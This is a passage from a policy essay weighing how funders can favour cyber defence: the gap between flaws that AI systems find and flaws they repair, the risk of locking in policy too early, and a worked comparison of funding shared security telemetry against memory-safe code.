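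Publishing the systems was probably still right. Their repairs help only people who can change the software, and maintainers who can't afford commercial tools gain the most. But the gap between the 86% of flaws found and the 68% repaired is worrying, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a system finds it. Funders who want to favour defence could focus on raising the repair rate, for example by paying for AI that tests whether a patch breaks anything, which attackers rarely need to know.

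### Choosing before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The risk of locking in a mistake differs between the four strategies. A supplier can stop collecting a useless log within a day, but a pool that has made the whole market dependent on three vendors would be very hard to undo.

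The choice also depends on how likely it is that private telemetry gives defenders a lasting edge. Suppose a grant for pooling telemetry would prevent ten serious intrusions a year if it does and two if it doesn't, while the same grant for memory-safe code would prevent six either way. Pooling is then the better choice only if the chance of a lasting edge is above 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a funder who can't estimate them should hesitate to choose pooling based on a vendor's forecast.

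A government that funds a pool with a grant could help fill in these numbers by requiring members to compare detectors trained with and without the shared records, and to publish the results whatever they are. If the records made little difference after a year, the government could move the money to repairs.
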